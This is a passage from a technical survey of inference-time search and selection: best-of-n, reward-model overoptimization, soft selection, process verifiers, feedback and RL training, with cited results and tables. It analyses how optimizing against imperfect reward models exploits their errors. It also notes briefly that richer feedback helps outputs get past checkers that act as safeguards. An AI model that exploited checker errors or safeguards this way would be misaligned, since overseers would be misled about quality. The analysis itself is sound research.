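E is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds n/ln(1/δ) times the generator's, and it shrinks as n grows. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every rule based on sampling and scoring. Best-of-n with the right n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so by this standard a more complicated rule could improve on it only a little.

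Too large an n still does damage, because the first term keeps growing. A simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism ranks the n answers by score, keeps the top n/M (rounded up), and returns one of those at random. With M = 100, this is plain best-of-100 when n = 100 and a random pick from the top 100 when n = 10,000. Either way, the answer comes from roughly the top 1% of scores. The regret is at most a constant times M·δ + E + 1/n, where E depends on M instead of n, so extra attempts only make the bound smaller.

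For large n, picking at random from the top 1/M of n samples amounts to rejection sampling with a pass rate of 1/M. With M = 100, its KL divergence from the generator stays near ln 100, or 4.6 nats, while that of best-of-n reaches 8.2 nats at n = 10,000. The reward model ranks an answer from the top 1% above a fresh sample from the generator 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the winner of best-of-100, even though both rules can make an answer at most about 100 times as probable as it was under the generator.

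A user still has to choose M. If the answers with the top 1% of scores are poor, this rule will return poor answers at any n. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where nobody needs protection against a large n. Their paper has no experiments, and its guarantees require very accurate reward models. If a reward model misorders one pair in ten, n·δ reaches 1 at n = 10 and the bound guarantees nothing, although best-of-n often helps in practice with that many samples.

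The two papers disagree about what to measure, but their theorems are compatible. Sriraman and Block object to squared error because doubling every score changes the error but not which answer best-of-n picks. They also doubt that a true numerical reward exists when the only evidence is people's preferences between pairs of answers. On their measure, InferenceTimePessimism's regret can be many times that of the top-fraction rule, even with the best β.

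Win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. A rule that returns a slightly better answer 99 times out of 100 and a disastrous one the other time still wins 99% of its comparisons. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average quality. They also explain that the earlier lower bounds relied on rare answers with very high true rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Win rate therefore seems reasonable for choosing between styles of chat response, but average quality is the better measure where a few answers matter far more than the rest. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

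### Softer choices and combined scores

*Soft best-of-n* also draws n answers, but picks among them at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T). A temperature T near zero gives plain best-of-n, and a very high T gives an ordinary random answer. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence is at most

ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−R/T))).

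This is never more than R/T nats, however large n becomes, so soft best-of-n also has a cap. But Huang and colleagues point out that the exponentially weighted distribution it approximates can fall short of the best possible guarantee at every temperature.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter generator, using a language-model judge as the measure of true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the fall. According to their analysis, plain best-of-n is better when the reward model is accurate, because random selection then only means passing over good answers.

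An older idea is to combine several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or using the lowest, so that an answer has to fool all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors but do not eliminate it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain why. Suppose questions have two possible answers and each model alone picks the right one 84% of the time, with normally distributed scores. Four models with independent errors would be right 97.7% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, four models reach 89.7%, and no number of them could exceed 92.1%. The formula for how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth has the same form.

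The method in that paper combines an ensemble with a soft choice. It scores each candidate by a weighted sum of several models' scores, one of which is the generator's log-probability for the answer. Changing the weight on that log-probability is equivalent to changing the generator's temperature, which is the "tempering" in the title. The researchers fit the weights on 200 questions with known answers, so a model whose scores are misleading on those questions gets a small or negative weight.

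They tested it on the remaining 1,119 GSM8K test questions, with four small language models as scorers. The table shows accuracy averaged over budgets of 20 to 200 attempts.

| Generator | One attempt | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Soft choice, fitted weights | Top weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
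| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from best-of-n itself. The fitted weights add at most 3.4 percentage points for the three weaker generators and nothing for the strongest. Always picking the sample with the highest weighted score also did better than the soft choice for every generator, which suggests that the labelled questions helped more than the randomness here.

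### Choosing n from labelled answers

Each of these rules has a setting to choose (n, M, β, T or a set of weights), and the reward model's scores can't show which value is best. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three generators on GSM8K and the OASST reward model. As n grew, the selected answers' average score kept rising, while their accuracy peaked and then fell. Finding the peak requires true labels, such as checked answers or customers' verdicts.

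Their estimator, BoN-DR, needs only one labelled answer per prompt, whereas an earlier method by Khalaf and colleagues needs a label for every candidate. It suits a company that has logged a chatbot's answers and users' reactions, and can request more answers but cannot see the model's probabilities for them. For each prompt, the company draws a pool of fresh answers and finds the share u that score lower than the logged one. If no two answers tie, best-of-n would return the logged answer n·u^(n−1) times as often as the generator does, the same factor that gave the KL divergence of best-of-n. Averaging the labels with these weights estimates the quality of best-of-n, and the company can reuse the same pool for every n.

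That estimate is noisy, so BoN-DR starts with a second model's predictions of the quality of the answers that best-of-n would pick, then uses the weighted labels to correct the errors in those predictions. The result remains valid even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with deliberately poor predictions, quality estimates based on them alone were off by 0.37 on average at n = 256, and the correction reduced this bias to 0.003.

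The method is least precise at large values of n, where overoptimization is most likely. At n = 256, a logged answer at the 99th percentile of scores gets a weight of about 20, while one at the 90th percentile gets almost none, so the estimate depends on very few labels. In the same simulation, the 95% confidence interval was nearly nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two ways to choose n. The first picks the value with the highest estimated quality. The second, more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on each value's improvement over a single attempt, adjusted for comparing many values of n. It picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, this keeps the chance of doing worse than a single attempt below a level that the user sets. InferenceTimePessimism and the top-fraction rule give no such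 assurance. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B and the OASST reward model, always using n = 256 often lowered accuracy, and the cautious rule led to fewer harmful choices than the rule based on estimated quality.

### The cost of a trustworthy curve

Many users instead choose n from a published curve of accuracy against the number of attempts. The highest point on such a curve may be highest partly by luck, so a safe choice requires error margins that hold for all values of n at once. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculate that 64 answers to each of 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, or 6,400 in all, are enough to draw an unbiased curve up to n = 64. A standard fixed design needs 192,000 answers to certify the whole curve to within 3.1 percentage points (1/32) with 95% confidence. At ten cents an answer, that is $19,200 instead of $640.

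The paired audit, a procedure that needs fewer answers, certified the curve with 79,133. Most of the variation in results, about three quarters at n = 64, comes from some questions being easier than others. This variation does not matter for a fixed list of questions if the audit runs every question equally often. The audit therefore runs each question twice with fresh answers and uses the disagreements between the two runs to measure the remaining noise. Once it has estimated accuracy precisely enough for the larger values of n, it stops generating the long runs that only those values need.

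Some of this sampling is unavoidable. Let K be the largest n and h the error margin. An answer that outscores everything else could appear in only a few of every thousand attempts and still change accuracy at n = K by more than h. Ruling this out takes on the order of K/h answers, about 2,000 in this study, even if each question's ordinary answers are all right or all wrong. Few of these answers need labels. In a run of 64, an answer needs a label only when it beats every earlier score, which happens about five times on average.

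The certificate covers only the 100 questions on the list. The number of answers needed to estimate the curve for new questions of the same kind grows as K/h² instead, because the differences between questions then matter again.

Certifying the curve at large n may not be worth the money. Sarkar and Baichoo found that, across 185 sets of stored answers, the median curve came within 3.1 percentage points of its highest accuracy by n = 10.

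## How much does guided search reduce the number of attempts?

The selection methods described so far check only finished attempts, so a mistake in the first line wastes everything generated after it. *Guided search* uses the checker earlier, either to drop a bad partial output or to help the generator with its next attempt.

The reduction is easiest to calculate for an idealized output of L steps, where the generator gets each step right with probability q and one wrong step spoils the whole output. A full attempt then succeeds with probability q^L, so checking only at the end takes q^(−L) attempts on average. A *process check* judges a partial output. If the check is perfect, the generator can redraw each bad step immediately, so each step takes 1/q draws on average and the whole output takes L/q. With 20 steps and q = 0.5, the generator draws an average of 40 steps with a process check,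 compared with about 21 million steps, or a million full attempts, when checking only at the end.

Guided search takes L/q steps on average, which is 1/q times the length of one attempt. If q = 0.5, L = 20, a full attempt costs ten cents and checks are free, the guided output costs 20 cents on average and the unguided one about $105,000. If the ten-cent attempt has 30 steps instead, an unguided attempt passes about once in a billion tries and a pass costs over $100 million, but the guided output still costs 20 cents. The saving is much smaller when steps are easy. With q = 0.9 and L = 20, a pass takes about 164 steps (eight full attempts) without guidance and 22 steps with it.

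Checking less often gives up much of the saving. If the check comes only after every k steps, the generator has to redraw k steps at a time until all of them are right, which takes L·q^(−k) steps in total. For L = 20 and q = 0.5:

| Check after every | Average number of steps drawn |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 40 |
| 2 steps | 80 |
| 5 steps | 640 |
| 10 steps | 20,480 |
| 20 steps (only at the end) | 21 million |

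This assumes that the generator can always complete an accepted partial output, and that its chance of a good next step is still q. Real tasks often break this assumption. For example, a proof can begin with five valid steps from which it can't be completed. A check that each step is valid accepts all five, and redrawing the sixth won't help. The search then needs either a check that rejects dead ends or a way to go back several steps.

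### Checking token by token

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study the case where each step is a single token in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They measure *oracle complexity*, the expected number of calls to the generator before it produces an acceptable output. Each call produces one token, and calls to the checker don't count. If only one string of D bits is acceptable and the generator picks bits at random, rejection sampling takes 2^D · D calls. *Tokenwise rejection sampling*, which redraws each token until the process check accepts it, takes 2D. With D = 20, these formulas give the two totals in the 20-step example.

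They also prove that producing an acceptable output can be very hard even when the rule for accepting one is simple. In their first example, a string of D bits is acceptable if it has an even number of ones. The generator picks the first D − 1 bits at random, then adds the bit that makes the count odd, unless those bits match one secret string. Finding the secret string takes on the order of 2^(D−1) calls. A process check based only on the evenness rule would not help, because any shorter string can still be extended to an even one. The check would have to account for which partial strings this particular generator can complete acceptably.

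The second example is the knapsack problem, in which the generator must choose some of D weights so that they add up to an exact total. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the chosen weights, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. A perfect process check would make the search easy, but to judge a partial choice, it would have to determine whether some of the remaining weights add up to the difference. That is another knapsack problem, so the checker would have to do the hard computation instead of the generator.

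Unlike ordinary rejection sampling, checking and redrawing one token at a time also changes the relative frequencies of acceptable outputs. For example, suppose all binary strings of a given length are equally likely, and a string is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. Tokenwise checking then produces the string of all ones followed by a single zero twice as often as any other acceptable string. This matters when a developer wants a representative sample, but not when someone needs only one valid proof.

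The algorithm that Botta and colleagues recommend can go back several tokens at a time. It has a quota Q of deletions and a stride B:

1. The generator adds one token, and the process check judges the text so far.
2. If the check accepts, the generator goes on to the next token.
3. If it rejects, the algorithm deletes the last B tokens and uses up one deletion from the quota.
4. The generator refills those B positions with the token it considers most probable at each one, then returns to ordinary sampling.

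Once the quota is gone, the generator finishes without any more checks.

The first test used a small model trained to write balanced brackets, with prompts unlike most of its training data. The process check was a single layer, trained on 792 examples, that read the model's internal state. On prompts where the model had already gone wrong, four deletions of six tokens each raised accuracy from 33% to 92%. On 10,000 new prompts, four deletions of four tokens each reduced errors from 240 to 179. Without the refilling in step 4, the model made 246 errors, about as many as the 240 it made with no check.

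In the second test, the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama wrote test cases for a short Python function. The table shows the share of the 800 requested tests that were correct and distinct.

| Method | Correct, distinct tests | Generator calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, best settings | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Process check with backtracking | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
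| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% | 122,933 |

The gain is far from exponential, as expected on a task where the generator already succeeds most of the time. A perfect, hand-written process check reached only 71.9%, so the generator's ability was the main limit here.

### When the process check makes mistakes

Small error rates in a process check add up over many steps. Suppose it accepts every good step but also a share f of the bad ones, judging each step separately. A perfect final check then catches the spoiled outputs, and the generator starts again from the beginning. A step passes with probability s = q + f(1 − q), and the average total is (L/s)·(s/q)^L steps. For 20 steps with q = 0.5:

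| Bad steps accepted (f) | Average number of steps drawn |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 5% | 101 |
| 20% | about 1,300 |
| 50% | about 89,000 |
| 100% | 21 million |

Even a poor process check greatly reduces the average number of steps at this length, but the average still grows exponentially with L. With 200 steps and f = 5%, the average is about 6.6 million steps, compared with 400 for a perfect check.

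*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a less wasteful way to recover than starting again from the beginning. Its process check estimates the *value* of a partial output, which for a pass/fail task is the chance that the generator would go on to pass from there. The simple way to use these values is to choose each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the estimated value of the resulting partial output. With exact values, this gives the same distribution as rejection sampling on finished outputs and can take exponentially less computation.

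If the estimated values are slightly wrong, the sampler's output drifts away from the intended distribution. In one of their examples, the generator writes *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and the final check rejects any text containing a *c*. If the estimated values are 10% too high after every *a*, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, the excess is about half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters, it is nearly five standard deviations, and the texts hardly resemble the intended sample. In another example, the estimates are correct but arrive one step late, so they give the sampler no guidance.

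The VGB algorithm adds the option of erasing the last step at every step. Erasing is weighted by the estimated value of the current text, and each possible next step is weighted as before. Suppose the current text has an estimated value of 0.2, and its two possible continuations are equally likely and have estimated values of 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are then 0.2 for going back and 0.15 and 0.05 for going forward, so the algorithm goes back half the time. If the current text's value is an overestimate, the continuations will tend to score lower than expected, which makes the algorithm more likely to go back. A late estimate also becomes useful, because it can still lead the algorithm to undo the previous step.

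Going back half the time makes the search slow, since a random walk needs on the order of H² moves to cover a distance of H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about H² moves are enough for an output of H steps if the final check is exact and every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth. For 20 steps that is around 400 moves, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound rises with the size of the errors, and is 16 times larger if estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. If the estimates are good only on average and there is no exact final check, the guarantee is weaker and the bound grows as H⁵.

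In the original experiments on brackets and Python test cases, VGB mostly matched the intended distribution better than simple guided sampling did, but it usually used more compute. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) later extended the method to generators that fill in a text in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extended it to continuous outputs such as images. The second paper warns that checker errors can slow the search, and that the compute spent on extra evaluations can cancel the gains when the compute budget is small.

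*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) shows that a search needs very little backtracking if the user has an exact estimate of how many more steps each partial output requires. The best strategy keeps the most promising partial output, draws a next step from it, and discards that step unless it brings the goal closer. It never has to return to an older branch. If the estimates have independent random errors, averaging repeated estimates keeps the number of draws polynomial. But if an adversary can choose the errors, even within a fixed percentage of the true value, the number of draws can be exponential, because the adversary can make every early branch look equally promising.

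This result is consistent with the guarantee for VGB, which also allows errors of any pattern within a fixed factor, because the two checks estimate different quantities. The check here estimates the number of remaining steps, so a 5% error in an estimate of 1,000 can hide 50 steps in the wrong direction. VGB's check estimates the chance of success, and a 5% error in that can hardly make a dead end look as good as a branch that can still succeed.

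### Compute and accuracy in recent systems

Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar made an influential early case for using compute this way in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). One method they studied, lookahead search, judges a step by the checker's score at a later point. Several newer studies also count the compute used for checking, which can determine whether guidance is worthwhile.

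Checking an answer takes little work when the question lists conditions that the answer must meet. One question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about other games in the series. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but confirming a candidate takes only a few. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured this difference on 100 BrowseComp questions. The model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls (mostly web searches) to find an answer and 18 to check one. There was almost no gap on GAIA, an easier benchmark, where the model K2 used 6.2 calls to solve a question and 5.8 to check the answer.

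*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of checker for solutions to mathematics problems. A *discriminative* verifier reads a solution once and returns a score, while a *generative* verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, scoring with the discriminative verifier took 2% as much compute as generating the solutions. Judging each solution once with the generative verifier took over 150% as much compute as generating them.

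| Task and generator | Procedure | Compute beyond the first row | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 | Vote among 8 answers | none | 35.7% |
| | Vote among 32 answers | about 560 tool calls | 40.8% |
| | Vote among 8, weighted by a verifier | about 100 tool calls | 45% |
| BrowseComp, K2 | Vote among 8 answers | none | about 10% |
| | Vote among 32 answers | about 370 tool calls | 15.2% |
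| | Vote among 8, weighted by a verifier | about 77 tool calls | 18% |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Vote among 32 answers | none | 66.6% |
| | Highest score among 32 | 2% | 60.8% |
| | Vote and average score combined | 2% | 69.1% |

The scores alone did worse than a simple vote, but combining them with the vote improved it and took almost no extra computation. Montgomery and colleagues found that when little computation was available, this combination also beat the generative verifier, by 6.1 percentage points at 5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per problem and by 2.5 points at twice that. Above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to generate 32 solutions, further solutions added little and the generative verifier did better.

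The verifiers in this table evaluate finished answers, so they reduce the number of attempts through better selection and can't match the exponential reduction from a process check. A search that uses the checker during the work can reduce attempts further, as Azarmehr and colleagues found on a small scale. They tested GPT-4 on 100 arithmetic puzzles that each required making 24 from four numbers. Their method solved 81% with an average of 15,300 tokens, while Tree of Thoughts, an older method that explores many branches in parallel, solved 74% with 19,200. In both cases, the model itself scored the partial solutions.

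Formal proof search is a better test of guidance because its final checker is sound, apart from rare bugs. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop in which a model edits a Lean file and, after every edit, gets back the compiler's errors and a list of what remains to be proved. If the checker rejects a submitted proof, another model call summarizes what has worked and what has failed, and the loop continues from the current file.

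With the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 (89%) of the 672 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench. It used one long run per problem, at an average of $1.08 per problem, including failures. Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof and assigns its parts to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model at an estimated $1.47, using the best of four runs and hints from informal proofs. A simpler baseline from Goedel-Architect's developers used the same model and solved only 54.5% of a 200-problem subset with 32 attempts per problem.

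Counting attempts is misleading in such comparisons, because one attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its plan, while one accepted h1 attempt went through 1,123 rounds of reflection. Moalla and colleagues therefore compare costs in dollars. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, they found that extending one h1 attempt could cost less than starting new ones. Restarts still closed most of the remaining gaps between h1 and more specialized systems, but often at a higher cost.

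Even with guided search, some problems take much longer than most. *LEVER* (2026) describes an earlier run in which another agent solved all 672 PutnamBench problems. Outside the 150 most expensive problems, the median time was 0.3 hours, but one problem took 5.5 days.

### What the generator learns from a failure

Feedback is more useful when it rules out more of the search space. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and only one sequence is right. The generator writes a full attempt every time and makes the best possible use of the feedback.

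| Feedback after a failed attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Rejection, which the generator ignores | about 1 million on average |
| Rejection, after which it never repeats that attempt | about 524,000 on average |
| A score equal to the number of right steps | at most 21 |
| The position of the first wrong step | 11 on average, at most 21 |
| The positions of all wrong steps | at most 2 |

A rejection with no other feedback rules out only one of a million possible sequences, so even never repeating a failed sequence only halves the number of attempts. A score is much more useful if it rises with each corrected step, because the generator can then change one step at a time and keep the changes that help. If the score stays at zero until every step is right, it gives no more information than a rejection. An explanation can be more useful than either because it shows which part to change.

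Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove a general version of the result for the first wrong step. In their model, a reasoning system keeps its failed attempts in view and becomes less likely to repeat any step it has flagged as wrong. Flagging the first wrong step rules out every continuation of it. If the system does this reliably enough, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options per step, even where independent attempts would take exponentially many.

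Wolf and colleagues show that feedback encouraging a wrong step lowers the chance of success, so in their model flagging errors is safer than praising progress. They also found that real reasoning models sometimes return to steps they have already identified as invalid, and that these loops account for many of the failures.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. Up to 50 independent attempts per problem rarely solved the hardest ones. Showing the model its previous attempt and the errors from the compiler that checked it gave the largest improvement of any component added, although the model still tended to repeat older mistakes. When the model kept its own notes on past attempts, it proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost than when it was shown the last five attempts in full.

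Feedback makes the prompt longer, but it doesn't necessarily increase the compute a search uses. *Compile to Compress* (2026) found that a prover given compiler messages wrote less text in total, because it no longer needed such long explorations. Running the compiler took almost no compute compared with running the model.

More detailed feedback can also stop helping. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten existing Lean proofs on a budget of $3 per problem, with an exact score for every version. Results improved when the budget covered more scored versions, but giving the model more information or a more structured procedure did not help. The model may already have had most of the information it could use from the exact score.

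Better feedback reduces the number of attempts needed to get work past a checker, whether or not the work is acceptable. This is a reason to consider limiting feedback where the checker serves as a safeguard.

### Errors that appear late

Guidance saves few attempts when nothing distinguishes a good start from a bad one until the end. Suppose the feedback in the model of Wolf and colleagues identifies only errors in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated them all. If each of the n steps has at least two options, the chance of choosing the right first step is no better after 2^(n/2) failures than at the start. For a 60-step solution, that is about a billion attempts. More generally, if the feedback flags a step up to Δ places after the first error, the bound on the number of attempts grows exponentially with Δ. The table of less frequent checks shows the same exponential growth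 with k.

Current models seem to have difficulty judging early choices in long tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models could pick the better option at a fork in a long piece of work. Accuracy fell as the deciding evidence came later. Raising the reasoning setting at the fork from lowest to highest made little difference, changing accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. If models can't foresee which early choices will fail, using them to check intermediate steps won't reduce the number of attempts much on such tasks.

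Longer searches also bring diminishing returns. In *FALCA* (2026), a web research agent receives reports from a second component that tries to disprove its current hypothesis. In one example, a report led the agent to drop a wrong candidate and search for the right one. On BrowseComp, half of the agent's correct runs finished within 20 rounds, 89% within 120, and 93% within 200.

For some tasks, even the finished output takes a lot of work to check. Zeng and colleagues give the example of software security, where writing a program may be fairly easy but showing that it has no vulnerabilities can take a full audit or a formal proof.

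## What changes when a model is trained to pass the check?

The searches described so far don't change the generator, so the next task takes just as many attempts. With training, a developer does much of the computation up front to change the generator once, and each later attempt is more likely to pass.

### From accepted outputs to a new generator

The simplest method is fine-tuning on accepted samples. A developer draws many attempts at a set of tasks, keeps the ones the checker accepts, and trains the model to imitate them. Ideally, the new model's first attempt follows the same distribution as the output of rejection sampling. In the opening example of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepted 220, of which 180 were acceptable. A model that imitated those 220 perfectly would pass every time instead of 22% of the time, provided the checker always gives the same output the same verdict. Its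 share of acceptable outputs would rise from 20% to 82%, the precision of the original search.

Distilling best-of-n works similarly, using scores. The developer draws n answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model on those answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the new model imitates them perfectly, one draw from it matches the best of n from the old model in quality. If n was already so large that the reward model was no longer reliable, the new model's answers will have the same flaws.

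The gains from distillation multiply when it is repeated. If a model reproduces the best of ten exactly, then the best of ten of its answers is equivalent to the best of 100 from the original. Six such rounds reach best-of-a-million with 60 attempts per training prompt. At ten cents an attempt, that is $6 per prompt, whereas sampling a million answers costs $100,000 every time. Exact imitation is an idealization, and errors presumably build up from round to round. Still, the high price of a very large n keeps most users of best-of-n from going far past the peak, and it offers much less protection once training is an option.

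Reinforcement learning starts from tasks and a checker, with no fixed set of examples. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model makes the next round of attempts. After many rounds, the model can readily produce outputs that the original model almost never would, whereas best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable.

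### When training pays for itself

A pass costs c/s₀ on average before training and c/s₁ afterwards, where c is the cost of an attempt and s₀ and s₁ are the old and new pass rates. Training that costs T therefore pays for itself once the number of uses exceeds

T / (c(1/s₀ − 1/s₁)).

Suppose training costs $10,000, an attempt costs ten cents, and the pass rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Each pass then costs $1 instead of $100, a saving of $99, so the training pays for itself by the 102nd pass. The saving depends almost entirely on how rare passes were before training, since raising the new pass rate to 100% would save only another 90 cents per pass.

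The same $10,000 takes much longer to recover when the model already passes often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run that raised the average success rate on its training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%. If every problem had those rates, each use would save about 15 cents, and recovering the $10,000 would take about 68,000 uses.

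The rule treats T as given, but T includes the cost of collecting the passes used for training. Collecting m accepted samples takes about m/s₀ attempts. If this were the only expense, T would be m·c/s₀, and break-even would come after m/(1 − s₀/s₁) uses. For 1,000 samples and the pass rates in the first example, that is 1,010 uses. So if fine-tuning on accepted samples raises the pass rate a lot, it pays off roughly when the developer needs more passes than the training set contains. But the developer still has to find the first pass without this training. At a pass rate of one in a billion and ten cents an attempt, that costs $100 million on average, unless training on easier tasks has already raised the rate.

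Training can also change the cost of an attempt. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, but its average response doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. It generated about 32,500 tokens per correct answer before training and 33,700 afterwards. Training nearly halved the number of attempts needed per correct answer but saved no tokens, so on these problems the only saving would be in checking. When the cost of an attempt changes from c₀ to c₁, the saving per use is c₀/s₀ − c₁/s₁. If this is negative, training never recovers its cost.

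### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

The 2022 study of overoptimization by Gao and colleagues also covers reinforcement learning. They used the same gold and proxy reward models as for best-of-n, but trained the generator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Gold reward again rose and then fell, but along a different curve:

R = d(a − b·log d).

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constants a and b are fitted separately, so they differ from those for best-of-n. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with natural logarithms. The gain disappears at e times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. One value of a fitted every size of proxy, but b was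 smaller for larger proxies.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, and both the improvement and the later decline came at larger divergences. In best-of-n, doubling the divergence requires roughly squaring the number of attempts. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence, when not penalized, grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling it took only about 1.4 times as many steps.

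This makes KL divergence a poor way to compare the two methods. Suppose the original model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes it do so every time. That change alone adds 4.6 nats of divergence, the same as selecting outputs that pass a 1-in-100 check, and it may not affect quality. Ten independent habits like this would add 46 nats. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore means something quite different for a trained model than for best-of-n.

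The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but it eventually reached a higher peak. Developers often add a penalty on divergence to keep the model near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so it did no more than stopping early would have done. (The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.)

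Collecting new human judgments during training should help more. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the generator directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how much training could change the model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people.

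Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose limits on divergence, the models performed best after a quarter of the training data, so overoptimization began before they had seen every example once. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so these experiments can't determine which formula describes the rise and fall.

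### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning with a reliable checker, such as one that compares final answers with known solutions, clearly raises a model's success rate on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that the original could not. The usual test gives both models many attempts at each problem and compares the share of problems each solves at least once. If training has only made rare successes common, the original should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

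Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models consistently solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts before training than after it. In one run, training raised single-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell as training went on.

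Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' coverage, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. They looked at GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The original model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them it reached at least one correct answer through valid reasoning. The original model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised coverage at every number of attempts.

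Later work supports the view that much of the ability is present before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems for which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's most probable answer was wrong before training and right afterward. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 random samples. This is fairly weak evidence about rare successes, because a single random sample from the original model was correct 23.5% of the time on average.

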